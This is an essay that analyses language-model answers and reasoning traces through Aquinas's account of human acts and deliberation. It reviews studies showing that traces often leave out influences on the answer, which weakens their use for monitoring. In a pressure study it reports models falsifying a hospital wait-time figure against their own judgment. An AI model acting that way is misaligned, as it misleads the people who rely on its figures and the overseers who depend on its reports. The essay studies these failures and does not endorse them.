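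It is harder to decide whether the answer could have been checked. If the customer mentions that she takes warfarin, a blood thinner, the pharmacist stops counting pills. A chatbot told the same thing will probably change its answer too, which a leaflet cannot do. When Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out (4 + 5) * 3, its network even kept an immediate response, 9, from becoming the output. But Aquinas means something stronger by the power to check an act. He says in question 13 that a human being can "will and not will, act and not act", because reason can find some good and some lack of good in any particular thing, and so can see it as something to take or to avoid. Given the same customer and the same question, the pharmacist could decide to say nothing until she had seen the customer's records. A chatbot may print "Please ask your doctor", but its network has run in its usual way and produced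 the likeliest text. The warfarin example shows that a chatbot can answer a different question differently, but not that it could have withheld its answer to the same question.

The pharmacist came to work to look after her customers, and this earlier intention still directs her reply at the counter, even while her mind is on the tablets. If someone interrupts her, she can say what she is doing. Other people formed the earlier intentions behind the model's answer. The developers wanted a system that gives accurate and careful answers, the company that deployed it may have written instructions that begin every conversation, and the customer wants to know about her pills. Aquinas similarly says, in the New Advent text, that an instrument has its power from the principal agent, who in a sacrament may be the one who instituted it or the one who uses it. The developers resemble the one who instituted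 the sacrament, and the customer resembles the one who uses it. Neither gives the model an intention of its own, and Aquinas does not think that an inanimate instrument needs one.

The model best meets the requirement of a settled disposition. Asked about ibuprofen a thousand times, it will give much the same advice in the same polite manner. *Virtuous AI?* (Tabaczek, 2024) considers whether such a disposition could amount to a virtue. It starts from a deliberately thin definition of virtue as a stable and reliable disposition to exercise some power, which makes the agent better at what it does. An AI system could meet this definition. Tabaczek's example is a text-correction program that improves with use as it begins to recognize words outside its dictionary and irregular verb forms that its users type.

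The thin definition leaves out how the agent acts. In a note, Tabaczek compares it with Robert Audi's distinction, drawn from Aristotle, between acting in accordance with a virtue and acting from it. A craftsman does well if his product is good, but a just or temperate act also requires that the agent know what he is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm character. Correct advice about painkillers is correct whoever or whatever gives it, so if the customer wants only the advice, the model has something very like the pharmacist's skill. Of Aristotle's three requirements for virtue, the model meets at best the last, firmness of character. It may always give frightened patients kind answers, but this is not evidence that it chose kindness.

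The absent-minded murmur is the worst match of the four, because an absent-minded person is thinking about something else, and a network processing the customer's question isn't processing anything else. The half-asleep reply is also a poor match, because the network works as well when it answers directly as at any other time. The reply at the counter is similar in that it comes promptly and reliably from something laid down earlier. The leaflet is similar in that it serves someone else's purpose. Among Aquinas's own examples, the clock comes closest because it works in a stable way and serves its maker's purpose, but it cannot adjust its answer as the network does when the customer mentions warfarin.

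### Whether a model can fall short

One objection would make most of this comparison pointless. It can be laid out as an argument:

1. Absent-minded, semi-deliberate and skilled acts are reduced or shortened versions of full human acts.
2. Only a subject capable of the full act can perform a reduced or shortened version of it.
3. A language model is not capable of full human acts.
4. So a direct answer belongs to none of these kinds, and only the operation of an instrument is left.

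The first premise is clearly true of semi-deliberate acts, which Aquinas and the manualists describe by what they lack. It is roughly true of skilled acts, because the scribe and the pharmacist can act without inquiry only because they or their teachers once inquired. It is less convincing about absent-minded acts. Nobody thinks a man ought to deliberate before he touches his beard, so the gesture does not fall short of anything. The name "act of a man" restricts such gestures to human beings, but a dog that scratches its ear is doing much the same thing. The absent-minded act therefore presupposes a subject with senses and an imagination, which is a less capable subject than the premise suggests.

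The second premise relies on the distinction between an absence and a privation, which is the absence of something that ought to be there. A stone can't see, but it isn't blind, because stones aren't supposed to see. For the same reason, only an agent that can deliberate can act semi-deliberately. For skilled acts, the premise depends on whether a skill must develop from the subject's own full acts, and Aquinas provides an exception.

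### Habits that come from someone else

The exception is the infused habit, such as the apostles' miraculous command of Greek. Someone might argue from this that a skill can come entirely from an outside source, and that training a model is a kind of infusion, in which developers give the network what they could not expect it to learn by living.

The details of the doctrine favor the objection, though. According to CCEL's *Whether any habits are infused in man by God?*, God gave the apostles a knowledge "of all tongues, which men can acquire by study or by custom". The apostles could already speak, and could have learned Greek in the ordinary way. The miracle was that they knew it without learning it. In reply to an objection that God works in each thing according to its nature, Aquinas says that God can do what nature cannot, but does nothing contrary to what suits the nature. An infused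 habit therefore perfects a power that its owner already has. When developers begin to train a network, its parameters are random numbers and it has no power of speech to perfect, so the first stage of training is more like making a speaker than like teaching one Greek.

The comparison fits the later stages of training better. By then the network can continue a text in almost any manner, from a sermon to an insult, and further training inclines it toward polite and accurate replies. This resembles the work of habits. In question 55, *The Essence of a Virtue*, Aquinas connects habits with rational powers because those powers are open to many acts. But openness to many outcomes is not unique to rational powers. Aquinas says almost the same of the water in a baptism, which can serve many uses until someone's intention fixes it to one, and the water acquires no habit. To count the trained politeness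 as a habit, one would need to show that the model is open to rudeness in the way a tired pharmacist is when he could snap at a customer and decides not to.

The two cases differ in another way. In the same question, replying to a quotation from Augustine, Aquinas says that God causes infused virtue in us "without our acting, but not without our consenting". Nobody asks a network for its consent, and it is hard to see what its consent would be. This difference should not be given too much weight, however, because Aquinas also holds that baptized infants, who cannot consent for themselves, receive the infused virtues. He compares them to sleeping people, who have habits they cannot exercise while asleep. Infants seem to qualify because they are creatures of the kind that reasons and will use the habit when they are older. The argument therefore depends again on the third premise, which cannot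 be settled without saying what kind of thing a model is.

### Reasons to deny that a model can act

Thomists usually answer from the nature of the intellect. Aquinas argues that a person can know what a painkiller is in general, as well as knowing a particular tablet, and that no bodily organ could have this general knowledge. Tabaczek applies this argument to AI, reasoning that intellect and free will belong to an immaterial soul, the form of a living human body, so engineers cannot build them from purely material parts. He concludes that properly human virtues are impossible in AI in principle, and he classes its goal-directedness as "teleonomy", biologists' term for behavior directed by a program. He holds that this is true even when new goals appear during training, because they still depend on the goals engineers introduced. He allows that a system may have analogues of some virtues,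 such as a "machine" knowledge.

This argument depends on its account of the soul, which many readers will not accept. For those who do, nothing about the model's performance could count against the argument, because even a model that gave pharmacists perfect advice would still be a mechanism, like a clock.

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*, a January 2025 note on artificial and human intelligence, agrees but relies less on metaphysics. It says that AI has sophisticated abilities to perform tasks "but not the ability to think", and that only the human being is truly a moral agent, who exercises freedom in decisions and accepts their consequences. It sometimes uses the word "choice" for machines, and explains this by quoting Pope Francis, who said that a machine makes a technical choice among possibilities using criteria or statistical inferences, whereas human beings can also decide in their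 hearts. In these terms, the chatbot made a technical choice of "yes" over "no", while the pharmacist made a decision.

The note also gives a reason not to count an answer's speed against it. Following Aquinas, it distinguishes *intellectus*, the mind's immediate grasp of a truth, from *ratio*, its step-by-step reasoning, and says that the immediate grasp comes first and grounds the rest. The pharmacist at the counter who knows at once that the two drugs are safe together is not thinking in an inferior way. So the directness of an AI's answer is not a reason to deny that it is thinking. The note's own reasons for denying this are that AI relies on computation over data, has no body, and has no lived history of moral formation. The last two bear more clearly on wisdom and empathy than on whether a system can grasp that two drugs are safe together.

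Keshet, an engineer at the Technion, reaches a similar conclusion without appealing to the soul. He argues that moral responsibility requires an agent who can make commitments, and that such an agent must have both intrinsic intentionality and self-attributed action. Intrinsic intentionality means that the agent's states are about something for the agent itself, and self-attributed action means that it can take its acts as its own. Together these amount to the free will that matters for responsibility. He says transformer-based systems have neither, so they are not fit subjects of responsibility.

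He explains intentionality by comparing a thought with a thermometer reading. When a person sees a dog in a yard and thinks "There is a dog in the yard", the thought is about the dog, and if there is no dog the person is mistaken. A thermometer that reads 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and if it is wrong it is broken. Likewise, the pharmacist who wrongly says yes to naproxen is mistaken, but the same error in a leaflet is a misprint. If a model is like the leaflet, it lacks even the imperfect knowledge that Aquinas gives to dogs, because a dog's hunger is about food for the dog. Intrinsic intentionality is therefore the more important of the two conditions for classifying direct answers, since it separates animals from thermometers, while the capacity to own one's acts separates adults from animals.

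Keshet's reasons for denying it to models are uneven. He says that training teaches a network to predict the next word given the correct previous ones, that its objective is statistical regularity rather than truth, and that sampling takes place only after training. This describes the first stage of training, but not the later stage, which uses ratings of the model's own replies. He also argues that a system trained on words alone has nothing to connect them to the world. He extends this argument to systems that also process images and sound because, he says, their use of these inputs is still limited, but this could change as the systems improve.

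His appendix replies to functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. He says that matching inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. But functionalists also care about the causes in between, and the experiments that swapped Texas for California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku tested those causes. His stronger point is that even a complete account of the causes would leave open whether the states mean anything *to the system*. A functionalist would say there is no such further fact, and neither side can settle this by examining a network more closely.

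Pakaluk (2026), in *Contradictions in Natural and in Artificial Intelligence*, a talk to the Pontifical Academy of St. Thomas Aquinas, gives a different reason to think that no subject stands behind an AI system's answers. He argues that such a system cannot truly contradict itself. A person who discovers a contradiction in something important to him may feel ashamed, and his response will change him. He may start a long investigation, or he may dismiss the matter and become more thoughtless. An AI system has no life for a contradiction to spoil, Pakaluk says, because it "exists in discrete sessions". If a colleague shows the pharmacist that she told one customer yes on Monday and another no on Tuesday, she will be embarrassed and look it up, and her later answers will be different. A chatbot shown the same two answers will apologize fluently, but its parameters will be the same for the next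 customer.

This difference matters, but it depends partly on how the systems are set up and partly on what they are. Developers use records of past errors in later training, and some products keep notes between conversations. Pakaluk would probably answer that this is only more training, and he says as much about the believer in his example, whose trouble is not that he needs to predict other people better. He also claims that AI has no end by nature and no end "toward truth imposed by art", only the goal of predicting the next token. A Thomist need not deny that AI can have an end imposed by art. If developers reward a model for accurate answers about drugs, they have given it an end by art, as a clockmaker gives one to a clock. Aquinas would object only if someone said the end was the model's own.

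### The case for artificial free will

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, makes the most developed argument on the other side. He proposes that anything has free will if it meets three conditions. It must be an intentional agent, which acts toward goals on the basis of states like beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities to choose from. And its intentional states must make the difference to what it does. A competent adult who signs a contract meets all three, unlike a sleepwalker who causes an accident. List says that judges and social scientists apply this standard to people every day, and that it does not require anyone to break the laws of nature.

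List tests whether a system meets the conditions by adapting the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means explaining a system by the beliefs and goals it would make sense for it to have. If this is the best explanation of what the system does, and especially if it is indispensable, List takes that as evidence that the system is an agent, though not proof, just as a driving license is evidence that someone can drive. He cites research by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that language models' representations of places and dates stay stable when the prompt is reworded, and who took this as a sign of the basic ingredients of a model of the world. Such findings count against the claim that these systems only echo the speech of people who know things.

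His second condition looks hard to meet, because a computer's next state may follow necessarily from its present one. List answers that what is possible depends on the level of description. Many detailed states of the machine correspond to a single broader description, such as "an adviser that has just received a question about painkillers". Only one thing can happen given the detailed state, but several can given only the broader description, and he thinks the broader level is the one that matters for choice, in people as in machines. He applies the third condition in the same way. His intention to vote yes explains why his arm goes up at a committee meeting, because without the intention the arm would stay down. Similarly, changing one internal representation in the Texas experiment changed the answer, though whether that representation worked as a belief is a further question.

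List says in a note that an agent's evaluation of its options may be anything from "slow and deliberative to fast and instinctive". So on his account a model's direct answer could be an exercise of free will, and so could the pharmacist's reply at the counter. He also thinks a free choice can be predictable. His friends know that he will order a drink without alcohol, because he always does, but it is still up to him. In reply to the complaint that chatbots act only when prompted, he says that an agent may be dormant for long periods, like a hibernating animal. He does not claim that any present system has free will, but he notes that the philosopher Martela has argued that agents built on language models have a "functional" kind.

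Aquinas would recognize much of this but would not call it choice. List thinks that great apes probably have free will in his sense, and he separates it from moral responsibility, which also needs moral cognition. Free will without moral responsibility is close to the imperfect voluntary. In New Advent's translation, the authority Aquinas quotes says that children and animals "act willingly but not from choice". On List's account, a sheep that eats one grass and refuses another might be choosing, if its behavior made no sense without beliefs and desires. Aquinas denies that the sheep chooses, because nature has already inclined its appetite to one grass, and a creature chooses only if its appetite can move toward several things. So even if some AI system had free will in List's sense, that alone would not bring its direct answers any closer to the pharmacist's than the hound's turn at the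 crossroads is.

The hound is also a problem for List's method. Its behavior at the crossroads is easiest to explain by supposing that it wants the stag and has ruled out two roads. Aquinas agrees that the behavior is ordered but attributes the order to another mind. A model's apparent beliefs and goals might likewise come from the reason of its developers and of the millions of people who wrote its training text. List anticipates part of this. He denies free will to a chess computer and a thermostat because one can explain them without mentioning choices, and he would ascribe it only where the explanation in terms of choice is clearly better. Whether he ascribes free will to a machine therefore depends partly on how well people understand it. If researchers could one day explain a large model as completely as a thermostat, List would have to stop ascribing free will to it, although the model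 had not changed. He could reasonably say that new evidence had corrected an earlier mistake.

The Thomist argument from origins has its own weakness. In Aquinas's view, God's art made human beings too, and God moves the human will without making its acts any less its own. So a Thomist cannot rely only on the fact that the order in a model came from someone else. He must add that the model has no intellect with which to make that order its own. List's argument casts doubt on this claim, while Tabaczek supports it with the doctrine of the soul. Keshet would add that treating a system as if it had beliefs helps people predict it but does not make those beliefs mean anything to the system. List deliberately does not require that they do, and says that a system could have free will without any experience.

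Suppose the third premise is false and some model can perform full human acts. Its direct answer to the customer would resemble that of the pharmacist who goes on counting tablets, rather than that of the half-asleep pharmacist. Sleep, drink and sudden passion weaken a person's judgment, while the model would be answering with everything it ordinarily uses to answer directly. We would therefore judge it as we judge the pharmacist counting tablets. She does nothing wrong by answering the question about acetaminophen without a pause. But when the customer asks about naproxen or mentions warfarin, she ought to put the tablets down and think, and a model that could also stop and think would be at fault for not doing so.

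## Whether a reasoning trace is deliberation

Many current models write a reasoning trace before they answer, which looks like the pharmacist putting the tablets down to think. The trace may include the names of the two drugs and a concern about bleeding that is dropped and later taken up again. It may only make the output longer, but if it is deliberation as Aquinas understands it, then a model that answers directly is like a pharmacist who could have stopped to think.

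There are at least four ways to read a trace. It may be real deliberation. It may be further automatic output, no different in kind from the answer that follows it. It may be a report that presents as reasoning something that had no part in producing the answer. Or it may be material for a person's deliberation, like a memo an assistant leaves on a manager's desk. These readings can overlap, since a trace that had no effect on the answer may still help the person who reads it. The experiments also favor different readings for different kinds of question.

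### What makes an inquiry counsel

In question 14 (full text at New Advent), Aquinas quotes a saying that every counsel is an inquiry but not every inquiry is a counsel. A pharmacist who asks what to tell a customer is taking counsel, because she wants to know what to do, while a chemist who asks how ibuprofen reduces pain is only inquiring.

The pharmacist asks about other medicines because she wants to relieve the customer's headache without harming her, so her inquiry starts from the will. John of Damascus, an eighth-century theologian, called counsel an act of appetite. Aquinas answers that it is an act of reason with something of the will in it, because it concerns what a person wants to do and because willing the end moves them to look for the means.

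Deliberation also requires something to find out. Aquinas quotes Damascene's remark that only those who lack knowledge take counsel, and he ascribes counsel to God only in the sense that God's judgment is certain, without inquiry. A human inquiry could in principle go on forever, because there is always another question to ask. In practice it starts from things that nobody questions, such as the prohibition of adultery, and it stops when it reaches something the person can do at once. It can also use temporary certainties. It is certain that Socrates is sitting for as long as he sits, and the pharmacist can rely in much the same way on the customer's word that she takes nothing else. The inquiry ends in a judgment, and choice follows.

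Aquinas does not require the inquiry to take a particular length of time. In *Of The Subject Of Sin*, he blames a man who lingers over a forbidden pleasure for dwelling on it, not for how long he takes. He quotes Augustine, who says such a man holds and turns over what he should have thrown out as soon as it touched his mind. So a man who notices the thought and keeps it can deliberate in a moment, and one who never notices what he is doing may daydream for an hour without deliberating.

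Aquinas is writing here about sinful pleasure, not counsel in general, but his point applies fairly well to traces. The length of a trace, even one of ten thousand tokens, is not evidence of deliberation. Better evidence would be that a consideration is raised in the text and then kept or dismissed, and that this affects the answer.

### Easy questions and hard ones

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the point in a trace where the answer is settled. They studied two large models that anyone can download, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to answer.

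The researchers compared three ways of predicting the final answer at each stage of a trace. A probe predicted it from the model's internal activity. In "forced answering", they cut the trace short and made the model answer immediately. A separate language model, the monitor, read only the text so far and predicted an answer if the text already pointed to one.

On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the monitor was. The researchers scored this mismatch by comparing how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over the trace, so a score near 0 means the two rose together. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, which scored 0.435 and 0.227.

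On a recall question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe was more than 90% confident of DeepSeek-R1's answer from the first step. The trace still began with a remark about needing to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change. On Damascene's principle, there was nothing left to take counsel about.

The researchers call such traces performative, but the traces fit the second reading better than the third, because a performance requires someone who wants to impress an audience. Boppana and colleagues themselves attribute the extra text to training, which rewards a correct final answer and does little to discourage length. Much of this text seems useless, since stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident kept 97% of its accuracy on the recall questions and saved 68% of the tokens.

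It doesn't follow that the model had already judged. The researchers trained the probe to predict the final answer, and a prediction can be right while the matter is still open. A man's sister may know that he will take the train before he has finished comparing it with the bus. Forced answering is stronger evidence because the answer comes from the model itself, but a man interrupted while deliberating will also name whichever option he is leaning toward.

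In some passages of the traces, the model appeared to reconsider, backtrack or suddenly realize something. In 215 of 522 traces on recall questions, the probe stayed at least 90% confident throughout. Such passages made up 2.0% of the steps in those traces and 4.5% in the others. They were more common where something was uncertain, which favors real inquiry, although some occurred where nothing was in doubt. The researchers could not establish whether the written reconsideration tends to come before or after a change in the probe's prediction. The order varied between tests and depended on how they defined a change.

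*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) calls the steps after a model has committed to an answer "epiphenomenal", because they have little effect on the final answer. Researchers can test whether the earlier steps have an effect by altering them. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted mistakes into traces and found that models relied heavily on the text for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others. The improvement from a trace did not seem to come from the extra computation alone.

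Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, did this on a larger scale. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. In a school arithmetic problem, they might change a 2 to a 7. With Gemma 2 9B, the mistake spread to the final answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on hard reasoning tasks. Because the kind of alteration differed between these sets, they also tried numerical changes alone on harder arithmetic, and the mistake spread in 64.5% of cases.

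On the hard tasks, then, the model's answer often depended partly on the text of the trace. This counts against reading those traces as a show, because a mistake planted in a story made up to fit a finished answer could not change that answer. It is weaker evidence of deliberation, because someone who is really inquiring should sometimes notice a false step and reject it, and in many of the hard cases the model carried on from the false step. People also do this, especially when the mistake is in their own handwriting.

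Some continuations corrected the mistake openly, noting that the problem gave 3, not 7. Others reached the right answer without comment. Jia and Mu could not count these two groups reliably, because the share of silent cases ranged from 4% to 89% depending on how they instructed the model that sorted the continuations. A silent recovery is also ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the trace, or it may have read the 7 and used the 3 from the original problem without mentioning it.

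*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports the suggestion that a trace be treated as a computational state that happens to be outside the model, rather than as a message to anyone. This fits many of these results. The trace would be like the carried digits in a long multiplication, which are there because the calculation needs them, and any information they give a reader is incidental. On this view a trace can be indispensable to the answer without being a report of anything. But working on paper is not deliberation in itself, since an accountant's column of figures doesn't deliberate. Whether the trace belongs to a deliberation depends on whether somebody is using it to decide something.

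### Influences that the trace leaves out

Another kind of test adds a hint to a question and checks whether the trace mentions it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) describe the usual design in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint toward a different option, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When the model switches to the hinted option, they count the trace as faithful only if it mentions the hint.

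In the best-known version, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues found that models trained to reason often mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time, though still more often than ordinary models did. Further training with rewards raised the share at first, but then it leveled off. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that reasoning models described the cues that influenced them much more reliably than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reached a similar conclusion to the first paper by looking for inconsistencies. For example, a model might argue for "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and again when the rivers are swapped.

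Those models are now old, and a single percentage could not settle the matter. *Lie to Me* (2026), a later study of the same kind, cites earlier evidence that a model's faithfulness varies with the task and the structure of the trace.

Zaman and Srivastava object to the test itself. With three small models they got the usual result, with at least 80% of the traces omitting the hint. But when they replaced whole traces with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of the failed cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. So some of the traces that failed the test had contributed to the answer. They also sampled many traces for each question. The chance that at least one of sixteen traces mentioned the professor's hint was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. Extra samples hardly raised the chance for hints hidden in the formatting. They conclude that a trace that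 omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false, and they found that a hint could influence the answer through the trace without appearing in it.

Their sampling argument offers little reassurance to a user, who reads one trace and not sixteen, but it helps clarify what kind of thing a trace is. Suppose the customer's confident manner sways the pharmacist, and she later explains her advice to a colleague only in terms of doses. Her explanation is incomplete, perhaps without her knowing it, but she did deliberate. Likewise, a failed hint test counts heavily against the trace as a report and much less against it as an inquiry. However, the pharmacist had thoughts that she didn't speak. If a model's only inquiry is the one it writes down, and the hint did not affect the answer through the written text, then something other than the inquiry determined the answer.

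### Thinking about what is at stake

Most of these experiments use examination questions, which call for inquiry but not for counsel. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) comes closer to Aquinas's subject by giving models a choice about what to do. In one scenario, Dana works in the administration office of a hospital where emergency patients wait thirty-eight minutes on average. The state pays a bonus if the average is below thirty, which covers three jobs, including Dana's. Dana can enter the true figure, enter twenty-nine, or ask for an extension.

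Each model faced 248 such scenarios twice, once as the person acting and once as an observer judging which option was right. As an observer, OLMo-3-7B consistently favored the honest figure, but as Dana it entered twenty-nine in 20 of 32 attempts. Across all the scenarios, two of the five models, OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, acted against their own judgment more under pressure than in versions of the same scenarios without it.

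Reblitz-Richardson then had these two models write up to 512 tokens before they chose, either reasoning about what was at stake or restating the situation in detail without evaluating it. Compared with the restatement, reasoning about the stakes lowered the probability of the forbidden option by 0.077 for OLMo-3 (from roughly 28% to 20%) and by 0.350 for Llama-3.1 (from roughly 50% to 15%). The two drops are not comparable, because Llama-3.1 usually finished reasoning within the limit and OLMo-3 rarely did.

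This experiment is the most direct test here of the idea that dwelling on the matter counts and time does not. Both conditions allowed the same amount of text, but the model's choices differed depending on what the text was about. This is hard to reconcile with the third reading, since the text changed what the model did. It is also evidence against the second reading, if "more automatic output" means that any extra text would have had the same effect. It favors the first reading, at least as a description of how the trace works.

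For OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson also tested the restatement with one added sentence that named the moral norm involved but included no reasoning about it. This produced about a third of the effect, though the estimate is rough. In the manualists' terms, the sentence supplied something like advertence, the awareness that an act has a moral quality, so part of what looked like deliberation in OLMo-3 may have been only advertence.

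The observer, whose judgment was the reference point, reasoned in free text before answering, while the actor had to reply at once with a single letter. Allowing the actor to reason made its situation more like the observer's, so it is not very surprising that their answers became more alike. Reasoning also reduced choices of the forbidden option by about the same proportion when there was no pressure, so it seems to have made the models more scrupulous in general rather than specifically better at resisting temptation.

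In these scenarios, the option that followed the rule was almost always also the less harmful one. To separate rule-following from harm reduction, Reblitz-Richardson used 264 scenarios in which obeying a written approval rule lets an imminent loss fall on someone who is absent. The agent could prevent the loss only by breaking the rule, openly and with nothing to gain. It could also contact the approver, which respects the rule but comes too late to prevent the loss. Reasoning made all three models tested less likely to protect the absent person. OLMo-3 shifted toward following the rule, and Llama-3.1 shifted mostly toward contacting the approver. GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller relative of the model in *Reasoning Theater*, chose the protective option in 140 of 258 scenarios without reasoning and in 65 with it.

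A conscientious clerk might also decide to follow the rule, so this doesn't show that the models failed to deliberate. Aquinas lets counsel take general rules for granted. But in question 74 he compares judgment to a court system, in which a case remains open as long as someone can refer it to a higher principle. A clerk who never asks what the approval rule is for has not referred the case to that higher principle, so the trace may be deliberation, but of a poor kind.

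In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) found that reasoning first can make a model's advice less consistent with the values it rated as worth encouraging. Using a collection of 4,941 requests for personal advice, they had models rate which of ten basic values, such as security or achievement, the advice should encourage. The models then wrote the advice, once directly and once after four steps of reasoning, and other models judged which values it encouraged. On 500 shared requests, GPT-4o's agreement with its own ratings fell from 0.453 to 0.415 when it reasoned first, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random labels score about 0.30. Agreement fell by similar amounts for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and rose slightly for Gemini 3 Flash, from 0.477 to 0.498.

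The researchers interpret this as reasoning that appears principled but isn't matched by conduct, which would favor the second or third reading. They also found that some values, such as achievement, appeared in GPT-4o's reasoning but not in its advice. That finding is less damaging than it looks, because a value can be properly weighed and then set aside. A friend advising someone on a job offer, for example, may consider how exciting the work would be and then recommend the dull, secure job.

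The drop in agreement is better evidence, but the study has no control like the same-length restatement, so the effects of length and content are hard to separate. Its reference point also differs, because the models seem to have rated the values without reasoning, whereas Reblitz-Richardson's observer reasoned first. Both results may therefore reflect the same tendency for quick answers to agree with quick answers and reasoned answers with reasoned ones. If so, reasoning changes what a model recommends, but whether it improves the recommendation depends on which answer is more trustworthy.

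### Whether a trace is only statistical selection

Keshet rejects the first reading altogether. He says that reasoning models add intermediate steps to the usual process and may generate several solutions and pick one, but that this remains "statistical selection rather than genuine deliberation".

He does not rest this on poor performance, and nobody now could, because reasoning models have proved major theorems that had long been open.

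These proofs do not settle whether a trace is counsel. Aquinas confines counsel to particular, changeable matters that bear on action, and a theorem is neither particular nor changeable. Finding a proof does require practical choices, such as whether to abandon an approach, and those are closer to what he means by counsel.

Keshet's first reason is that the intermediate steps come from the same mechanism as all the model's other output, which produces tokens according to learned patterns. If that were enough to rule out deliberation, the pharmacist wouldn't deliberate either, because her reasoning comes from the same mechanism as her reflexes, namely neurons that fire according to connections adjusted by experience. A description of neurons or token production leaves out reasons whether or not the person or model has any.

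Keshet can reply that the pharmacist's thoughts mean something to her, which is his main argument against machine agency. But then the objection rests entirely on that argument, and the remarks about statistics add nothing. A Thomist can reply instead that neurons do not explain the pharmacist's reasoning either, because understanding belongs to an immaterial intellect. This avoids the difficulty, but the objection to the model is then that it has no intellect, which would apply equally if no statistics were involved.

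Keshet's second reason is that models select among alternatives by likelihood, consistency or an outside score, without recognizing reasons as reasons. His example is a model that produces several explanations and picks the most frequent. Some systems work this way, but many traces contain only one line of thought with revisions, and no vote. Voting can also be part of deliberation, as when a panel of doctors that disagrees about an operation decides by counting hands. The panel's vote is deliberative because each doctor has weighed the case, so whether the model in Keshet's example deliberates depends on whether a single trace can weigh anything.

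His claim that sampling takes place only after training fits reasoning models even less well than it fits other models. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes a method called STaR, in which a model generates traces and developers train it further on those that reached the correct answer. Later systems use related methods. A trace therefore takes its form partly because similar traces led to correct answers. But a faulty derivation that reaches the right answer can earn the same reward as a sound one, so there is reason to expect that some traces explain poorly why an answer is right.

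Keshet accepts that an agent in a determined world could have free will if it responded to reasons, and experiments can partly test whether a model does. In Reblitz-Richardson's study, the models' choices responded to the content of what they had written about the stakes. Keshet would answer that responding to content is not the same as recognizing it as a reason. As evidence, he says that a model may assert in one context that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two.

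But this sort of inconsistency varies from model to model. Tulu 3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct share the same pretrained parameters but differ in their later training. Llama acted against its own judgment under pressure, while Reblitz-Richardson detected no such gap in Tulu 3. Keshet's argument is about a whole class of systems, but later training can apparently remove or prevent this fault, so it is not inherent to the class.

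So the experiments are compatible with the first reading, and Keshet's remarks on statistics do not rule it out. The remaining obstacle is that, for Aquinas, counsel begins with willing an end. A trace about painkillers starts from the customer's request, and nothing in these experiments shows that the model wants her headache to go away. A critic who thinks the model wants nothing can accept every result about planted mistakes and moral stakes without changing his mind.

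### Counsel for somebody else's decision

The fourth reading avoids this obstacle because it places the willing in a person. In their article *Verdad, prudencia y mediación técnica*, Peirats and Arteaga (2026) say AI can legitimately take part in counsel (*consilium*), but they reserve command (*imperium*) for human beings. Command is the act by which reason puts a judgment into effect, as when the man in the train example tells himself to book the ticket. It presupposes a choice of the will, which they say a machine entirely lacks.

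Peirats and Arteaga imagine a charity whose software advises it to refuse help to a family because past data put the chance of failure at 80%. A manager who simply accepts the figure has abdicated her responsibility, whereas a prudent one treats it as a warning and visits the family, where she may discover community support or a desire to change that the data could not record. She needs *gnome*, the ability to judge well in cases where the common rules fail. They think that AI lacks *gnome* but is very good at *synesis*, sound judgment by the common rules. The scenarios about the approval rule partly support this view, since reasoning generally moved the models away from the justified exception. However, some models had chosen the exception quite often before they reasoned, so it would be too strong to call them blind to exceptions.

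Peirats and Arteaga are less convincing about how AI takes counsel. Aquinas distinguishes *eubulia*, the virtue of inquiring well, from *eustochia*, a knack for quickly guessing the right answer. They assign AI the second because it gives immediate results and skips inquiry. This fits a direct answer well enough, but not a trace that tries one approach, finds a contradiction and begins again. On hard questions, the answer often depends on such steps. Their view is also hard to reconcile with their own claim that AI is an overgrowth of *ratio*, the part of the mind that reasons step by step. Their other reason for denying AI *eubulia* is stronger. Good counsel requires a good end, and a system that will plan for a wicked end as efficiently as for a good one does not have the virtue, however carefully it inquires.

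Aquinas's account of deliberation allows for outside help. He derives *consilium* from a word for sitting together, and explains that in particular cases one person notices what another misses. He also says that a master takes counsel about what he will do through his servant, because someone who acts through an instrument is in a way one cause with it. On the fourth reading, the person who consults the model is the one who deliberates, and the trace is one of the things she consults.

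A trace does not have to be faithful for a reader to check its reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* separates whether an answer is correct from whether the trace is a valid derivation of it, and a competent reader can often check the second without knowing anything about the network. Someone who reads in a trace that ibuprofen can be dangerous for people with kidney disease can look it up, whether or not that sentence influenced the model's answer. The reader makes a mistake only if she takes the trace as an account of why the model answered as it did. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend that people keep using traces for communication and monitoring but not accept them as explanations without further checks.

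### The pharmacist's question again

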